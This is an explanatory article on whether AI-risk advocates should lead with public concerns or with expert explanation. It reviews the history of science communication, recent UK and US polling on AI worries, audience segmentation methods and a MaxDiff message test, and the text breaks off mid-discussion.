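# How AI advocates can start from public concerns, and whether it works better than expert explanation

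## What does it mean to start from people's concerns about AI?

Organisations that campaign for safer or more responsible artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to talk about first. Explanation-led communication opens with what experts think the audience needs to understand, such as how the technology works and where it might fail. Concern-led communication opens with something the audience already worries about, such as a job, a child or an electricity bill. Campaigners often hear that they should use more concern-led communication, but this involves changing several things about a message at once.

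Suppose a group wants a law that makes AI companies submit new models to independent safety tests. Its leaflet might begin like this:

> Developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text, then adjust it using ratings of its answers. They run evaluations, sets of test tasks that they often design and mark themselves, to find out whether the finished model can do dangerous things. These tests can miss behaviour that appears only in use. We want a law requiring independent testing before release.

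Or it might begin like this:

> Your thirteen-year-old talks to a chatbot after you have gone to bed. You don't know what it tells her when she is unhappy, or whether anyone outside the company has checked. We want a law that requires independent testing of chatbots before release.

Both leaflets make the same request, word for word, but almost everything before it differs: the topic, the amount of explanation, the emotional pitch, and even who seems to be talking (an engineer in one, perhaps another parent in the other). They also differ in their frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, which suggests what the problem is and who should solve it. In the leaflet about training, the problem is that companies test their own systems, so the obvious remedy is an outside tester. The leaflet about the thirteen-year-old presents the problem as a child alone with a product, and a reader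 could sensibly conclude that the remedy is an age limit. If the parent's version collected more signatures, the group would not know which change caused the increase, or whether the people signing wanted the law.

### Two kinds of advocate

Some advocates work mainly on present harms, meaning damage that AI is already doing or that people widely expect soon, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and harm to children. They often call their field "responsible AI". Others, who often call their field "AI safety", work mainly on catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills very large numbers of people, and on existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. The labels are loose, and people from both groups could sign the leaflets above.

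Two texts that differ over which AI risks to emphasise both tell readers to listen to the public's concerns. *Responsible science communication can be a catalyst for trust in technology*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, argues that talk of extinction overshadows nearer risks such as deepening inequality. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, which the Long Term Future Fund paid for, is a guide for organisations that work on existential risk.

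The two groups have to do different things to follow this advice. A campaigner against biased hiring software who opens with a rejected applicant is already talking about the harm she wants to end. A campaigner who fears extinction and opens with a child's chatbot still has to connect the chatbot to extinction, and some of the audience may not follow, or may feel tricked when they realize that extinction was the intended subject.

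### From lecturing to dialogue

The idea is much older than AI campaigning. Histories of it usually begin in Britain with *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report from the Royal Society, the country's national academy of science. It is known as the Bodmer report after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. The group argued that better public understanding of science would promote national prosperity, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. They wanted science lessons for every pupil up to sixteen, more science in the newspapers, and scientists who would learn to talk to the public and "consider it their duty". Information would flow mostly from scientists to everyone else.

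Critics soon called the thinking they saw behind such efforts the deficit model. This is the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, so supplying facts will bring agreement. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the name to a draft paper Brian Wynne of Lancaster University wrote for a workshop in May 1988. She then looked for the model in the Bodmer report and was surprised to find very little of it. The group had written that wider understanding would not automatically produce consensus, and that it would improve decisions without necessarily making them "right". Nerlich had only looked quickly, and a colleague pointed her to a passage closer to the stereotype. In it, the group noted that people who knew more science gave basic research more support, and took this as a reason to explain it more.

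So the label probably describes how experts tend to think better than it describes the report that made it famous. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) similarly accepted the criticism of what many experts took to be common sense, but thought the critics had wrongly tied the deficit model to the use of large surveys. Whether knowledge changes attitudes is a separate, empirical question, covered later with the tests of explanation.

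Wynne's own evidence came from hill farmers. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the uplands of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, with assurances that it would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

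*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with the farmers to explain what went wrong. The three-week forecast was based on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, the caesium kept passing from soil to grass to lamb. The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would lock up the caesium, the farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned in, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead anyway, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. The last restrictions ended only in June 2012, after 26 years, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

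Wynne concluded that the farmers judged the advice by the conduct of the people who gave it, and that their ability to follow technical information was not the main issue. They remembered that the authorities had been secretive about a serious reactor fire in 1957 at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. Some scientists did win the farmers' trust. Nisbet describes staff of a local research institute who lived in the area, spoke plainly and admitted what they were unsure of.

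In a Times Higher Education review headlined *Woolly thinking in the field*, the biologist Lewis Wolpert criticised a later book co-edited by Wynne. He took its case studies to show that local people had great difficulty understanding science and were suspicious of experts, which he found "hardly surprising".

A more practical reason for care in applying the case to campaign messages is that the officials did talk about what the farmers cared about most, which was when they could sell their lambs. They failed because their answer was wrong, they gave it with far too much confidence, and they ignored people who knew better. The case is good evidence that listening and trust matter, but it offers almost no evidence on whether a leaflet should open with a worried parent.

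By 2000 the critics' view had reached Parliament. A House of Lords committee, with Wynne as one of its two specialist advisers, published *Science and Society*. In Hansard (2001), the official record of debates, the committee's chairman, Lord Jenkin, summed up its main messages. The committee found "a crisis of trust" alongside a healthy public appetite for popular science. It also concluded that people who seem hostile to science may be objecting to experts who reduce a public question to a scientific one and so push aside other legitimate concerns. It therefore wanted "a new mood of dialogue" to replace one-way efforts at "public understanding". The government accepted almost all of the committee's 26 recommendations. *Science and society, 20 years on*, from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, describes the report as widely credited with a shift in policy towards public engagement.

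The older view persisted. In that same debate Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, praised the report but said that people's initial objections to science often shrink once somebody has explained the issues clearly. He wanted scientists to do much more explaining. In *The lure of rationality*, Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) attributed this persistence partly to scientific training, which leads scientists to believe that audiences process information rationally. In *Scientist versus nonscientist*, Kirkpatrick (2025) found that American science and engineering students who identified strongly as scientists were more inclined to agree with the deficit view, and that the link was stronger when they saw non-scientists as a threat to science. Technical staff at an AI organisation may well be inclined towards the same view.

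### Rules for talking about risk

A parallel tradition developed in the United States among officials who faced angry residents near polluted sites. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published seven "cardinal rules" of risk communication by Vincent Covello and Frederick Allen. The EPA reprinted them in a 2002 handbook for staff who deal with communities near hazardous waste. The third rule is "Listen to the public's specific concerns", and the reason given is that people often care as much about credibility, competence and empathy as about risk levels and statistics.

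Covello and Sandman (2001), in *Risk communication*, describe four stages in how organisations have dealt with the public. Organisations first ignored the public, then learned to explain their data better, then learned to hold a real dialogue, and a few have tried to treat the public as a full partner. Covello and Sandman place the 1988 rules in the dialogue stage. They argue that explaining the data well is still very useful when the danger is large and few people are upset, as with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. It seldom helps when the danger is small and people are furious.

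Covello and Sandman's best example is the medical waste that washed up on north-eastern beaches in the late 1980s. New Jersey officials kept telling residents that the waste was not dangerous, residents kept replying that it was disgusting, and the dispute escalated. Rhode Island's health commissioner called the waste an outrage and promised to stop it at any cost, but added that the health risk was negligible. According to Covello and Sandman, residents there began to wonder how much of their money the commissioner planned to spend.

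The story is only suggestive, because it comes from two practitioners and compares two states that may have differed in other ways. The commissioner was also trying to calm people down, whereas AI advocates mostly want people to stay worried and do something about it. Covello and Sandman do count raising the alarm as part of risk communication (they mention seat belts and smoking), but the emphasis on listening grew largely out of disputes with people who were already angry. An AI advocate may instead face an audience that is mildly uneasy and busy with other things.

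### Five claims inside one piece of advice

"Start from people's concerns" can mean any of the following, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Choose a topic people care about. To test this, a researcher would keep the structure of the message and change its subject, for instance from children to power bills.
2. Put that topic first. Here the subject stays the same and only the order changes, so that the parent's worry comes before the account of model testing or after it.
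3. Explain less. The opening stays, and the researcher cuts the passage on how developers train and evaluate models.
4. Listen and show empathy. These are really two things. A leaflet can express sympathy without anyone having listened, and an organisation can listen for months and then write something cold.
5. Use a speaker the audience trusts. The words stay the same, and the messenger, the person or body who delivers them, changes from an AI researcher to, say, a children's doctor.

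The Cumbrian case and the 1988 rules are mainly relevant to listening and trusted speakers. They provide little evidence that topic or order matters, although those are the parts of the advice that a campaigner can most easily follow.

The cleanest way to separate the claims is a randomised experiment. Researchers assign people by chance to different messages, or to no message, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else. They can then credit a difference in outcome to the message. The two leaflets at the start of this section would make a poor experiment because they differ in too many ways at once.

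The results also depend on what the researchers count as success. A topic can worry nearly everyone who is asked about it and still have low salience, meaning that people think it is less important than other issues. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is alarming and then choose a candidate based on food prices. Agreement also does not guarantee mobilisation, which means getting people to act, for example by signing a petition, writing to a representative or attending a meeting.

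### Persuading people, or letting them set the agenda

Advocates who take up the advice may have either of two goals. Many want to persuade people of a view their organisation already holds. They have already decided what law they want on independent testing, for example, and the public's worries help them decide how to present it. The existential-risk guide tends towards this goal. It suggests informing people about AI risks partly so that some of them choose careers reducing those risks. It sets aside much of the research on involving the public in decisions, on the grounds that this research concerns regulators. It values listening partly as a way to learn how people respond to a message and partly for ethical reasons.

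Other advocates want the public to help decide what to ask for. Ibison discusses the People's Panel on AI in *AI and the power of narratives*, written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity. The panel's members attended public events about AI, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and then wrote recommendations for industry, government, academics and civil society. Ibison also wants civil society groups to tell stories about AI that speak to people's values and concerns, so one organisation can have both aims.

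They are easy to confuse, and the EPA handbook mixes them. In its first rule, the goal is "an informed public, not to defuse public concerns". A few pages later, the agency tells staff that the ultimate goal is to help a community "appropriately calibrate their level of outrage", which seems to assume the agency knows the right level.

An experiment can show whether a message persuades, but it is much less useful for judging whether an organisation has shared control of its agenda, because the result that matters may be that the organisation changes its own mind. Suppose the group with the leaflets holds a series of meetings, and parents say they care little about independent testing and want chatbots kept out of schools. A group that only wants to persuade them will look for a better opening paragraph, but one that meant to share the agenda has to consider changing its request.

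## What worries people about AI, and how do audiences differ?

A group that wants to persuade people or share its agenda with them has to find out what worries them. Recent polls in Britain and the United States show more pessimism than optimism about AI. The most common worries are lost jobs, fake images and videos, and privacy, followed closely by harm to children and relationships. But a common worry can have low salience, and small changes in a question can produce very different totals.

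### What the newest surveys found

The most recent British figures are in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use, as popularity starts to wane* (2026), based on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. In the survey, 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023, while the share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. The survey also found that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use. The two most common reasons, concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for working the way they already do (22%), have little to do with losing a job or protecting a child.

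Public First, a London research firm, published a much larger poll the same month, covering more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported that common fears included losing jobs to AI, losing human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a report for the news site Politico, listed Americans' top worries as misinformation, job loss and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Researchers disagree about whether fear of losing control of AI is growing, which matters for the later question of whether to lead with extinction.

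Public First also asked each year from 2024 to 2026 whether AI would make society better or worse. In 2024, 39% of Americans said better and 34% said worse. By 2026, 31% said better and 40% said worse. The change was sharpest among Americans aged 18 to 24. Optimists in that group led by 4 percentage points in 2025, but pessimists led by 13 in 2026.

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) focuses on employment. Between 16 and 22 April, the pollster Opinium asked 2,000 people across the UK how worried they were about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI". Of these, 28% were very worried and 41% somewhat worried, a total of 69%. Opinium asked separate samples the same question, and 69% of 1,002 young people, 68% of 1,000 university students and 63% of 506 employers were very or somewhat worried. Employers were therefore nearly as worried as the other groups.

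*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) covered a wider range of worries. Diffusion, the research organisation Stone runs, surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025 and held five focus groups. The survey recruited extra voters from ethnic minorities and closely fought constituencies, and Stone weighted the answers to match the adult population. Respondents were asked whether future advances in AI made them more excited or more concerned, and 69% chose concerned and 19% excited.

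Respondents also rated their concern about a list of possible effects of AI. Fake photographs and videos ranked highest, with 77% extremely or very concerned, followed by loss of privacy (64%), threats to children's safety (58%), the replacement of low-paying jobs (55%), and AI taking control of nuclear weapons (53%). Nearly half (47%) were as concerned about higher energy or water bills, but British campaigners who have heard that they should lead with power bills may want to consider how many other worries ranked higher.

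Stone also asked people how likely they thought these effects were. People expected to lose privacy and to see low-paid jobs replaced, and they worried about both. Threats to children's safety alarmed them a lot but seemed less likely. So the parent in the leaflet about the thirteen-year-old might find the subject frightening and still assume that it happens to other families.

Some worries are more mundane. In the *Public Engagement Survey* that Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) ran between November 2025 and March 2026, 74% of respondents were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

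### How much depends on the question

Two British surveys asked about jobs in several ways within five months, so their results can show how wording changes the answer.

| Survey | Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | December 2025 | AI's effect on the jobs available for people who want work | 74% negative |
| King's College London | April 2026 | Worry about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% very or somewhat worried |
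| King's College London | April 2026 | Whether AI will destroy far more jobs than it creates | 57% agreed |
| Stone | December 2025 | Concern that AI will replace low-paying jobs | 55% extremely or very concerned |
| King's College London | April 2026 | Whether AI will mainly be replacing workers in five years | 47% agreed |
| Stone | December 2025 | Concern that AI will replace high-paying jobs | 26% extremely or very concerned |
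| King's College London | April 2026 | Whether AI will destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22% agreed |

A campaigner could accurately quote either 74% or 22%. The figures differ partly because the questions cover different things, and a person can expect job losses without expecting riots. The answer options also explain part of the gap. "Somewhat worried" is an easy answer to choose, and it made up more than half of the 69%. The questions on civil unrest and on replacing workers offered several competing forecasts, which split pessimists' answers.

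Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed research on attitudes to AI, mostly from North America and Europe, and warned that results depend heavily on wording, question order, timing and the choice of sample. The review separated what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do. The vast majority of the about 1,800 survey questions in its database were about what people think.

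That is a problem for advocates, who usually want people to act. The April survey from King's College London suggests how large the gap between worry and action can be, even when the action is talking to one's own child, which is much easier than writing to a member of parliament. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about how AI might affect their child's career. Yet among parents of 11-to-29-year-olds, only 31% had talked to their child about it, and 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it.

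The same people can also sound hopeful or gloomy about AI depending on whose future the pollster asks about. In Public First's 2026 poll, as Dahlkamp reported, Americans who thought AI would improve their own lives outnumbered those who thought it would make them worse by 5 points. Pessimists led by 9 points when the question was about society, and by 4 when it was about the next generation. People would therefore bring different expectations to a message about "your life" than to one about "your children's lives."

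International surveys are also hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, reports that 59% of respondents worldwide thought in 2025 that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covered 25 countries in the same year and found more people concerned than excited. The two surveys covered different countries, but both results could be true even of the same people. In the Stanford data, 52% said AI products made them nervous, so some respondents must have expected more benefits than drawbacks and still felt nervous.

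As the American polling company Gallup prepared AI questions for more than 140 countries in 2026, it was still unsure whether its definition of AI would produce comparable answers in different places, or whether people who had never used AI could give meaningful answers.

### Worried about AI, but more worried about other things

The clearest evidence that concern and salience can diverge comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for action on AI risks. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. It emphasises that relationships came first, but the three-point gap is much smaller than the differences that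 wording alone produced in the British surveys.

When Seismic asked people to rank AI among other problems, they placed it low, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People fear that AI will make two of those four worse. Someone afraid of losing her job to software may well rank unemployment first and AI near the bottom without contradicting herself.

A survey by Public First a year later had a different result. According to GZERO Media, slightly more than one in three people counted the development of AI as a leading worry for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalries between countries. The two surveys differ too much to establish that AI became a leading public issue in those twelve months. Public First asked about the next five years, which favours a technology that people expect to grow, and it counted anyone who put AI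 among several top concerns. It also polled in 15 countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, while Seismic's five were all in Europe and North America. AI may still have become a leading issue over that year, since it was in the news constantly and some measures of sentiment got worse.

Asking people to name the most important problem without giving them a list is a stricter test, because they have to think of AI unprompted and put it ahead of everything else. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It put a similar question to people in 107 countries between March and October 2025, and Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy, work, governance and safety came top. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) noted that Americans most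 often named politics.

Open-ended questions also have a drawback. A man who answers "jobs" because a chatbot has just replaced half his department is probably counted under work rather than AI. The method will therefore tend to understate AI's importance if people mostly experience it through other issues. To find out whether AI's salience is rising, a pollster would have to ask the same people, or at least the same kind of sample, an identical question every few months, and ideally follow it with "what makes you say that?"

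### Do people see AI as a separate problem?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one part of a larger set of social, technological and economic pressures that make life harder and less secure. They call this the "grievance complex". They start from the finding that better-off respondents were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned. Wealthier people also tend to trust institutions more, according to surveys by the communications firm Edelman. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that these facts are connected because people who do well out of the current system see AI as part of a system that works, while people who do badly see it as one more thing done to them.

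Several later findings are consistent with this. In the British survey, 68% thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would mostly benefit working people and the middle class. Stone found the same belief in all five focus groups, where people with quite different politics raised it unprompted. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll in five countries, found that most people on low incomes feared being left behind.

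But this evidence is indirect. Stone's question about who benefits offered only the two groups and "not sure", so respondents couldn't say that AI would help everyone. The focus groups show that people talk about inequality when they discuss AI, but Seismic's theory also depends on people bringing up AI when they discuss rent or wages.

Some findings fit less well with the idea that worry about AI comes mainly from being badly off. King's College London found that excitement about AI varied with education and employment status, but worry about job losses did not vary in the same way. Familiarity might explain part of the difference in excitement, since Stone found that 31% of people who had used AI tools were excited about AI, compared with 11% of those who had not. Some of the most hopeful respondents in Public First's poll lived in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, which are much poorer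 than the countries Seismic surveyed. Grievance might still matter within a country even if it does not explain differences between countries.

A better test would measure income, AI use and trust in institutions together, and check whether distrustful people worry more about AI than trusting people with similar incomes and AI use. Until somebody does this, Seismic's reading is a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, an advocate could talk about insecure work and mention AI as one of several causes. But the audience might then reasonably want higher wages or stronger unions, and have no interest in tests for AI models.

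### Differences between audiences

Women are more sceptical of AI than men, and this is one of the more consistent differences between audiences. In the April survey from King's College London, 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, while men were much more evenly split. University students were more favourable than the public as a whole (43% compared with 24%), but male students were still clearly more favourable than female students.

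Age differences are harder to summarise. In the British data that Stone analysed, people under 35 were more excited about AI than average. The June survey from King's College London found that Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, used AI more regularly than millennials or baby boomers but were also more likely to limit their use of it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported that net positive feeling about AI among Britons aged 18 to 24 fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Young people seem more enthusiastic than their elders but warier than they used to be, so a campaign that treats them as either fans or victims will misjudge many of them.

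Stone found that 27% of people with children under 18 were excited about AI, compared with 19% of all adults. This may be partly because parents of young children are often under 35 themselves. Parents can also like AI at work but dislike their children using it at home. Among parents in Seismic's survey, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI and 52% about a friendship.

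Views differ more between countries than between any of these groups. In Public First's poll on whether AI would improve society, the United States and Canada had the most negative views, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, while Nigeria had the most positive. Stanford HAI cautions against assuming that opinion in optimistic countries is settled, because nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise of any country in its data. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* draws on a survey by Mandate to argue that people in English-speaking countries already consider AI harmful and want to restrain it, whereas continental Europeans are undecided about it and want guardrails. An American leaflet might therefore need different arguments, as well as translation, for use in Germany.

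An AI organisation's technical staff may be the audience it knows best but also the least typical. In figures compiled by Stanford HAI, 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. For medical care, the figures are 84% and 44%.

### How researchers divide the public into segments

Age and gender are crude guides to what people think, so researchers often group people by shared attitudes instead. These groups are called segments, and Trippenbach and colleagues describe Seismic's method for finding them in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

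The survey used fifteen pairs of opposed statements. For each pair, respondents moved a slider towards the statement they preferred. An invented example is "AI will give people like me more opportunities" at one end and "AI will take opportunities away from people like me" at the other. The researchers chose pairs they expected to divide people, covering attitudes to the world in general as well as to AI.

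Answers varied more on some sliders than on others, so the researchers rescaled each question to have an average of zero and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of one. This kept the questions with the widest spread from dominating. The researchers also weighted the answers to reflect each country's population and gave the five countries equal importance.

**Combining questions that overlap.** People who expect AI to destroy jobs probably also expect it to harm the economy. If a survey has five questions on that theme and one on voting, the theme will count five times. Principal component analysis deals with this by turning the original answers into a new set of scores. Each score is a weighted sum of all fifteen answers:

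score = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + … + w₁₅ × answer₁₅

The method picks weights so that the first score captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible. Each later score captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier scores. Seismic's first three scores accounted for 49% of the variation, so a chart of them leaves out about half of the differences between people's answers.

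Each respondent is now a point in a space whose axes are the new scores. To find clusters, Seismic used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as several overlapping clouds, each densest in the middle. The computer starts with a guess about where the clouds are. It calculates the probability that each person belongs to each cloud, uses those probabilities to adjust every cloud's position, shape and size, and repeats the two steps until the clouds stop changing. Seismic preferred this to k-means, a common alternative that assigns each person to the nearest centre and can merge small, unusual groups into large ones.

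**Deciding how many clusters to keep.** More clouds nearly always fit the data better, just as more lines on a map always follow the coast more closely. The researchers used the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

BIC = −2 × log(likelihood) + k × log(n)

Here the likelihood measures how well the model fits, *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower result is better. With 10,000 respondents, each extra quantity adds about 9.2 to the penalty, so it lowers the result only if it improves the fit by more than that. On this basis Seismic chose twenty segments and assigned each person to their most probable one. Someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one segment and a 35% chance of belonging to another went entirely into the first.

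The researchers then picked five of the twenty segments. People in these five were more inclined to take civic action, and they were more concerned about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were more exposed to it. The researchers focused most on two segments, which they named Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, partly because these groups vote in large numbers and know more about AI.

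The last step depends much more on judgement than the others. Researchers looking for people to join a boycott, or for voters who might change party, could have picked a different five from the same twenty segments. The criterion shows that twenty bell-shaped clouds describe these answers efficiently, but it doesn't prove that there are twenty types of people. If the real groups have irregular shapes, the model may need several clouds to cover a single group.

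Other researchers arrive at very different numbers of groups. Stone divides the British public into six mindsets, according to how concerned and how excited people are about AI, who they think will win and lose from it, and whether they think change is too fast. Climate Outreach, a British charity that advises on how to talk about climate change, uses seven segments of the British public, based mainly on broader values and beliefs. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, and described two segments. These totals do not contradict one another, because the researchers asked different questions for different purposes. Six or seven groups are far easier for a campaign team to remember than twenty.

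Climate Outreach's approach is likely to be more useful to a group that works on many issues, since values change slowly and affect more than one opinion. Stone's mindsets should be better at separating people by their views on AI. He reports that they predict policy views, voting and reactions to messages more reliably than any single demographic trait. The link with policy views is not very surprising, because he built the mindsets from opinions about AI, so the link with voting is more informative. A campaigner who only wants people to agree that strong laws are needed to make AI safe hardly needs to divide the audience. Among the whole British public, 85% wanted such laws, as did 96% and 94% of people in the two mindsets whose voters were most likely to switch parties.

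### What segments cannot show

Seismic Foundation announced the results of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) to the press with a headline declaring that the public was "ready to mobilize". The survey supports only the narrower claim that some groups are both concerned about AI and generally inclined to take part in public life. Their members might act on AI, or they might keep acting on housing and climate change.

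A worrying message may persuade more people in a less concerned segment than in the most worried one. Suppose that 60% of World Guardians would sign a petition on AI without any persuasion, and 62% would sign after reading a leaflet written for them. In a less concerned group, the same leaflet might raise the share from 10% to 20%. The World Guardians would still supply more signatures per thousand people, but the leaflet would add only 20 per thousand among them, compared with 100 in the other group. A survey of attitudes measures roughly where each group starts, but not how far a message will move it.

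To find that out, researchers would have to run a randomised experiment within each segment, showing some members the tailored message and others a general one. This requires a very large sample. Ten thousand respondents in twenty segments average 500 per segment, or about 100 per segment in each of Seismic's five countries, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Seismic did later compare messages on different themes with a sample of Americans, a test the next section examines.

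In practice, a campaigner outside a supermarket also cannot tell a Tech-Positive Urbanite from anyone else. She has to guess from clues such as neighbourhood, age or favourite newspaper, and any of these will lead her to misclassify some people.

### Listening to 47 people

All of these surveys are limited because the researchers chose the questions. Respondents could say how much they worried about deepfakes but had no easy way to object that deepfakes were the wrong topic. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, tried to avoid this by starting the conversation with people's own priorities for their communities.

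*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes the project, which involved 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, in south London, during 2024. The institute worked with "community researchers", local people who knew the area and could bring in neighbours whom AI researchers seldom hear from. Participants first discussed what makes a community or society good, then whether AI would help or get in the way.

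They talked about fairness, social connection, and services that let people live meaningful lives. They accepted that AI mattered to the British economy, but thought economic growth was only one part of the public good. They also doubted that any programme would do much good if it treated social problems as things for AI to solve. Someone who holds that view might tell a pollster that she is moderately concerned about AI in healthcare, and the poll would not show that her real objection is to the closure of the local clinic.

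People's expectations of AI also reflected local circumstances and political cultures, and communities wanted more control over how AI entered their lives. A national survey can compare Belfast with Southampton if it samples enough people in each, but it will rarely show that residents want to make these decisions locally unless it includes a question about this.

The study cannot show how common these views are, because it included only 47 people and the institute deliberately sought out people who are missing from most research. O'Keeffe presents it as a complement to surveys. An advocacy group could first use conversations like these to discover worries it had not thought of and the words people use for them, then run a survey to find out how many others share those worries.

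The study also shows how easily specific worries become vague when a report summarizes them. The institute's researchers drew up four expectations from what they had heard and developed them with participants at a final workshop in March 2025. AI should be "pro-social and equitable", "relational and ethical", "future-focused and ambitious" and "responsibly deployed". These expectations are so broad that an AI company and its strongest critic could both endorse them. An advocate would probably learn more from the discussions of facial recognition in policing and AI in social care, which O'Keeffe singled out because feelings there were especially strong, unexpected or divided.

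## Which concerns move people to act?

Surveys and conversations can show what worries people about AI, but a campaign also needs to know which worries will get someone to sign a petition or turn up at a meeting. Two studies have compared AI harms with this in mind. In an American test of short messages, messages about jobs and children did best. In a British experiment, environmental harm did best and jobs did only moderately well. Extinction came last in both. But the studies measured different things, and most of their evidence is about what people said would move them to act.

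### An American test of eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

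They used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each respondent saw fifteen random sets of four messages, drawn from the eighteen, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. People asked to rate messages out of ten tend to give everything a seven or an eight, but with MaxDiff they have to reject something.

Fifteen sets of four come to 60 showings per person. Spread over eighteen messages, that is about 3.3 showings of each message per person, or roughly 3,500 showings of each message across the whole sample. The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is to count them:

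score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose people saw a message 3,500 times, chose it as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. Scores range from −1, for a message chosen as the least compelling every time, to 1, for one chosen as the most compelling every time. Researchers often use a statistical model instead, which follows the same logic but also accounts for the other messages on the screen.

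People choose exactly one best and one worst message from each set, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. One message can only do better if others do worse. A score of zero means that people chose a message as best and worst equally often, not that it had no effect on them.

When Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores by theme, jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children had similar scores, so the exact wording seems to have mattered little for that theme.

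The order varied somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to both leading themes, and even people without children ranked the children theme second. Messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues summarise existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their own breakdown most groups ranked it last or second to last, and people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

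Each message was shown 3,500 times, so chance differences between respondents are probably a small problem. The small number of messages is a bigger one, because three sentences per theme cannot represent everything an advocate might write about it. One mental health message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. Without it, mental health would have averaged zero, the middle of the scale. Better sentences about extinction might have raised that theme too, although its score was very low.

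### Why a ranking cannot show that a message works

The test had no control group, meaning a group that sees no message and so shows what people would have done anyway. This matters more than it might seem to. Imagine that 20% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, and consider three invented sets of results:

| | Both messages help | Only the jobs message helps | Both messages put people off |
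|---|---|---|---|
| Sign after no message | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sign after a jobs message | 32% | 23% | 18% |
| Sign after an extinction message | 27% | 20% | 12% |

The jobs message beats the extinction message in every column, so all three columns could produce the same MaxDiff ranking. But a campaign would want to use both messages in the first case and neither in the last. The ranking can help an advocate who has already decided to send a message choose which one, provided people can tell which message would move them.

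The message test may not be able to show which concerns move people to act. Respondents compared messages side by side, which almost never happens outside a survey. Someone who finds a leaflet on the doormat decides whether to read it or throw it away, with no rival leaflet to compare it with. Respondents also didn't have to sign or write anything.

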